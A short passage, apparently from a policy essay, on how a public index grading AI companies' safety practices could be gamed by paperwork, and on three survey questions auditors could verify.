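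Power's objection applies to all of this work. A company can raise its score by writing a more detailed document, and the graders cannot see whether anyone follows it. The report cards in Kenya also suggest that public grades may not put pressure on companies. AI developers may be more sensitive to their reputation with regulators and recruits than a rural clinic is to its own reputation, but that is a guess.

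The Index's survey of companies already covers whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use of models. It could add three questions: how old the oldest unresolved serious finding is, how many exceptions to the safety framework are in force, and how the last unannounced drill compared with the last announced one. A company could refuse to answer or give a flattering figure, but auditors with inside access could check the answers.
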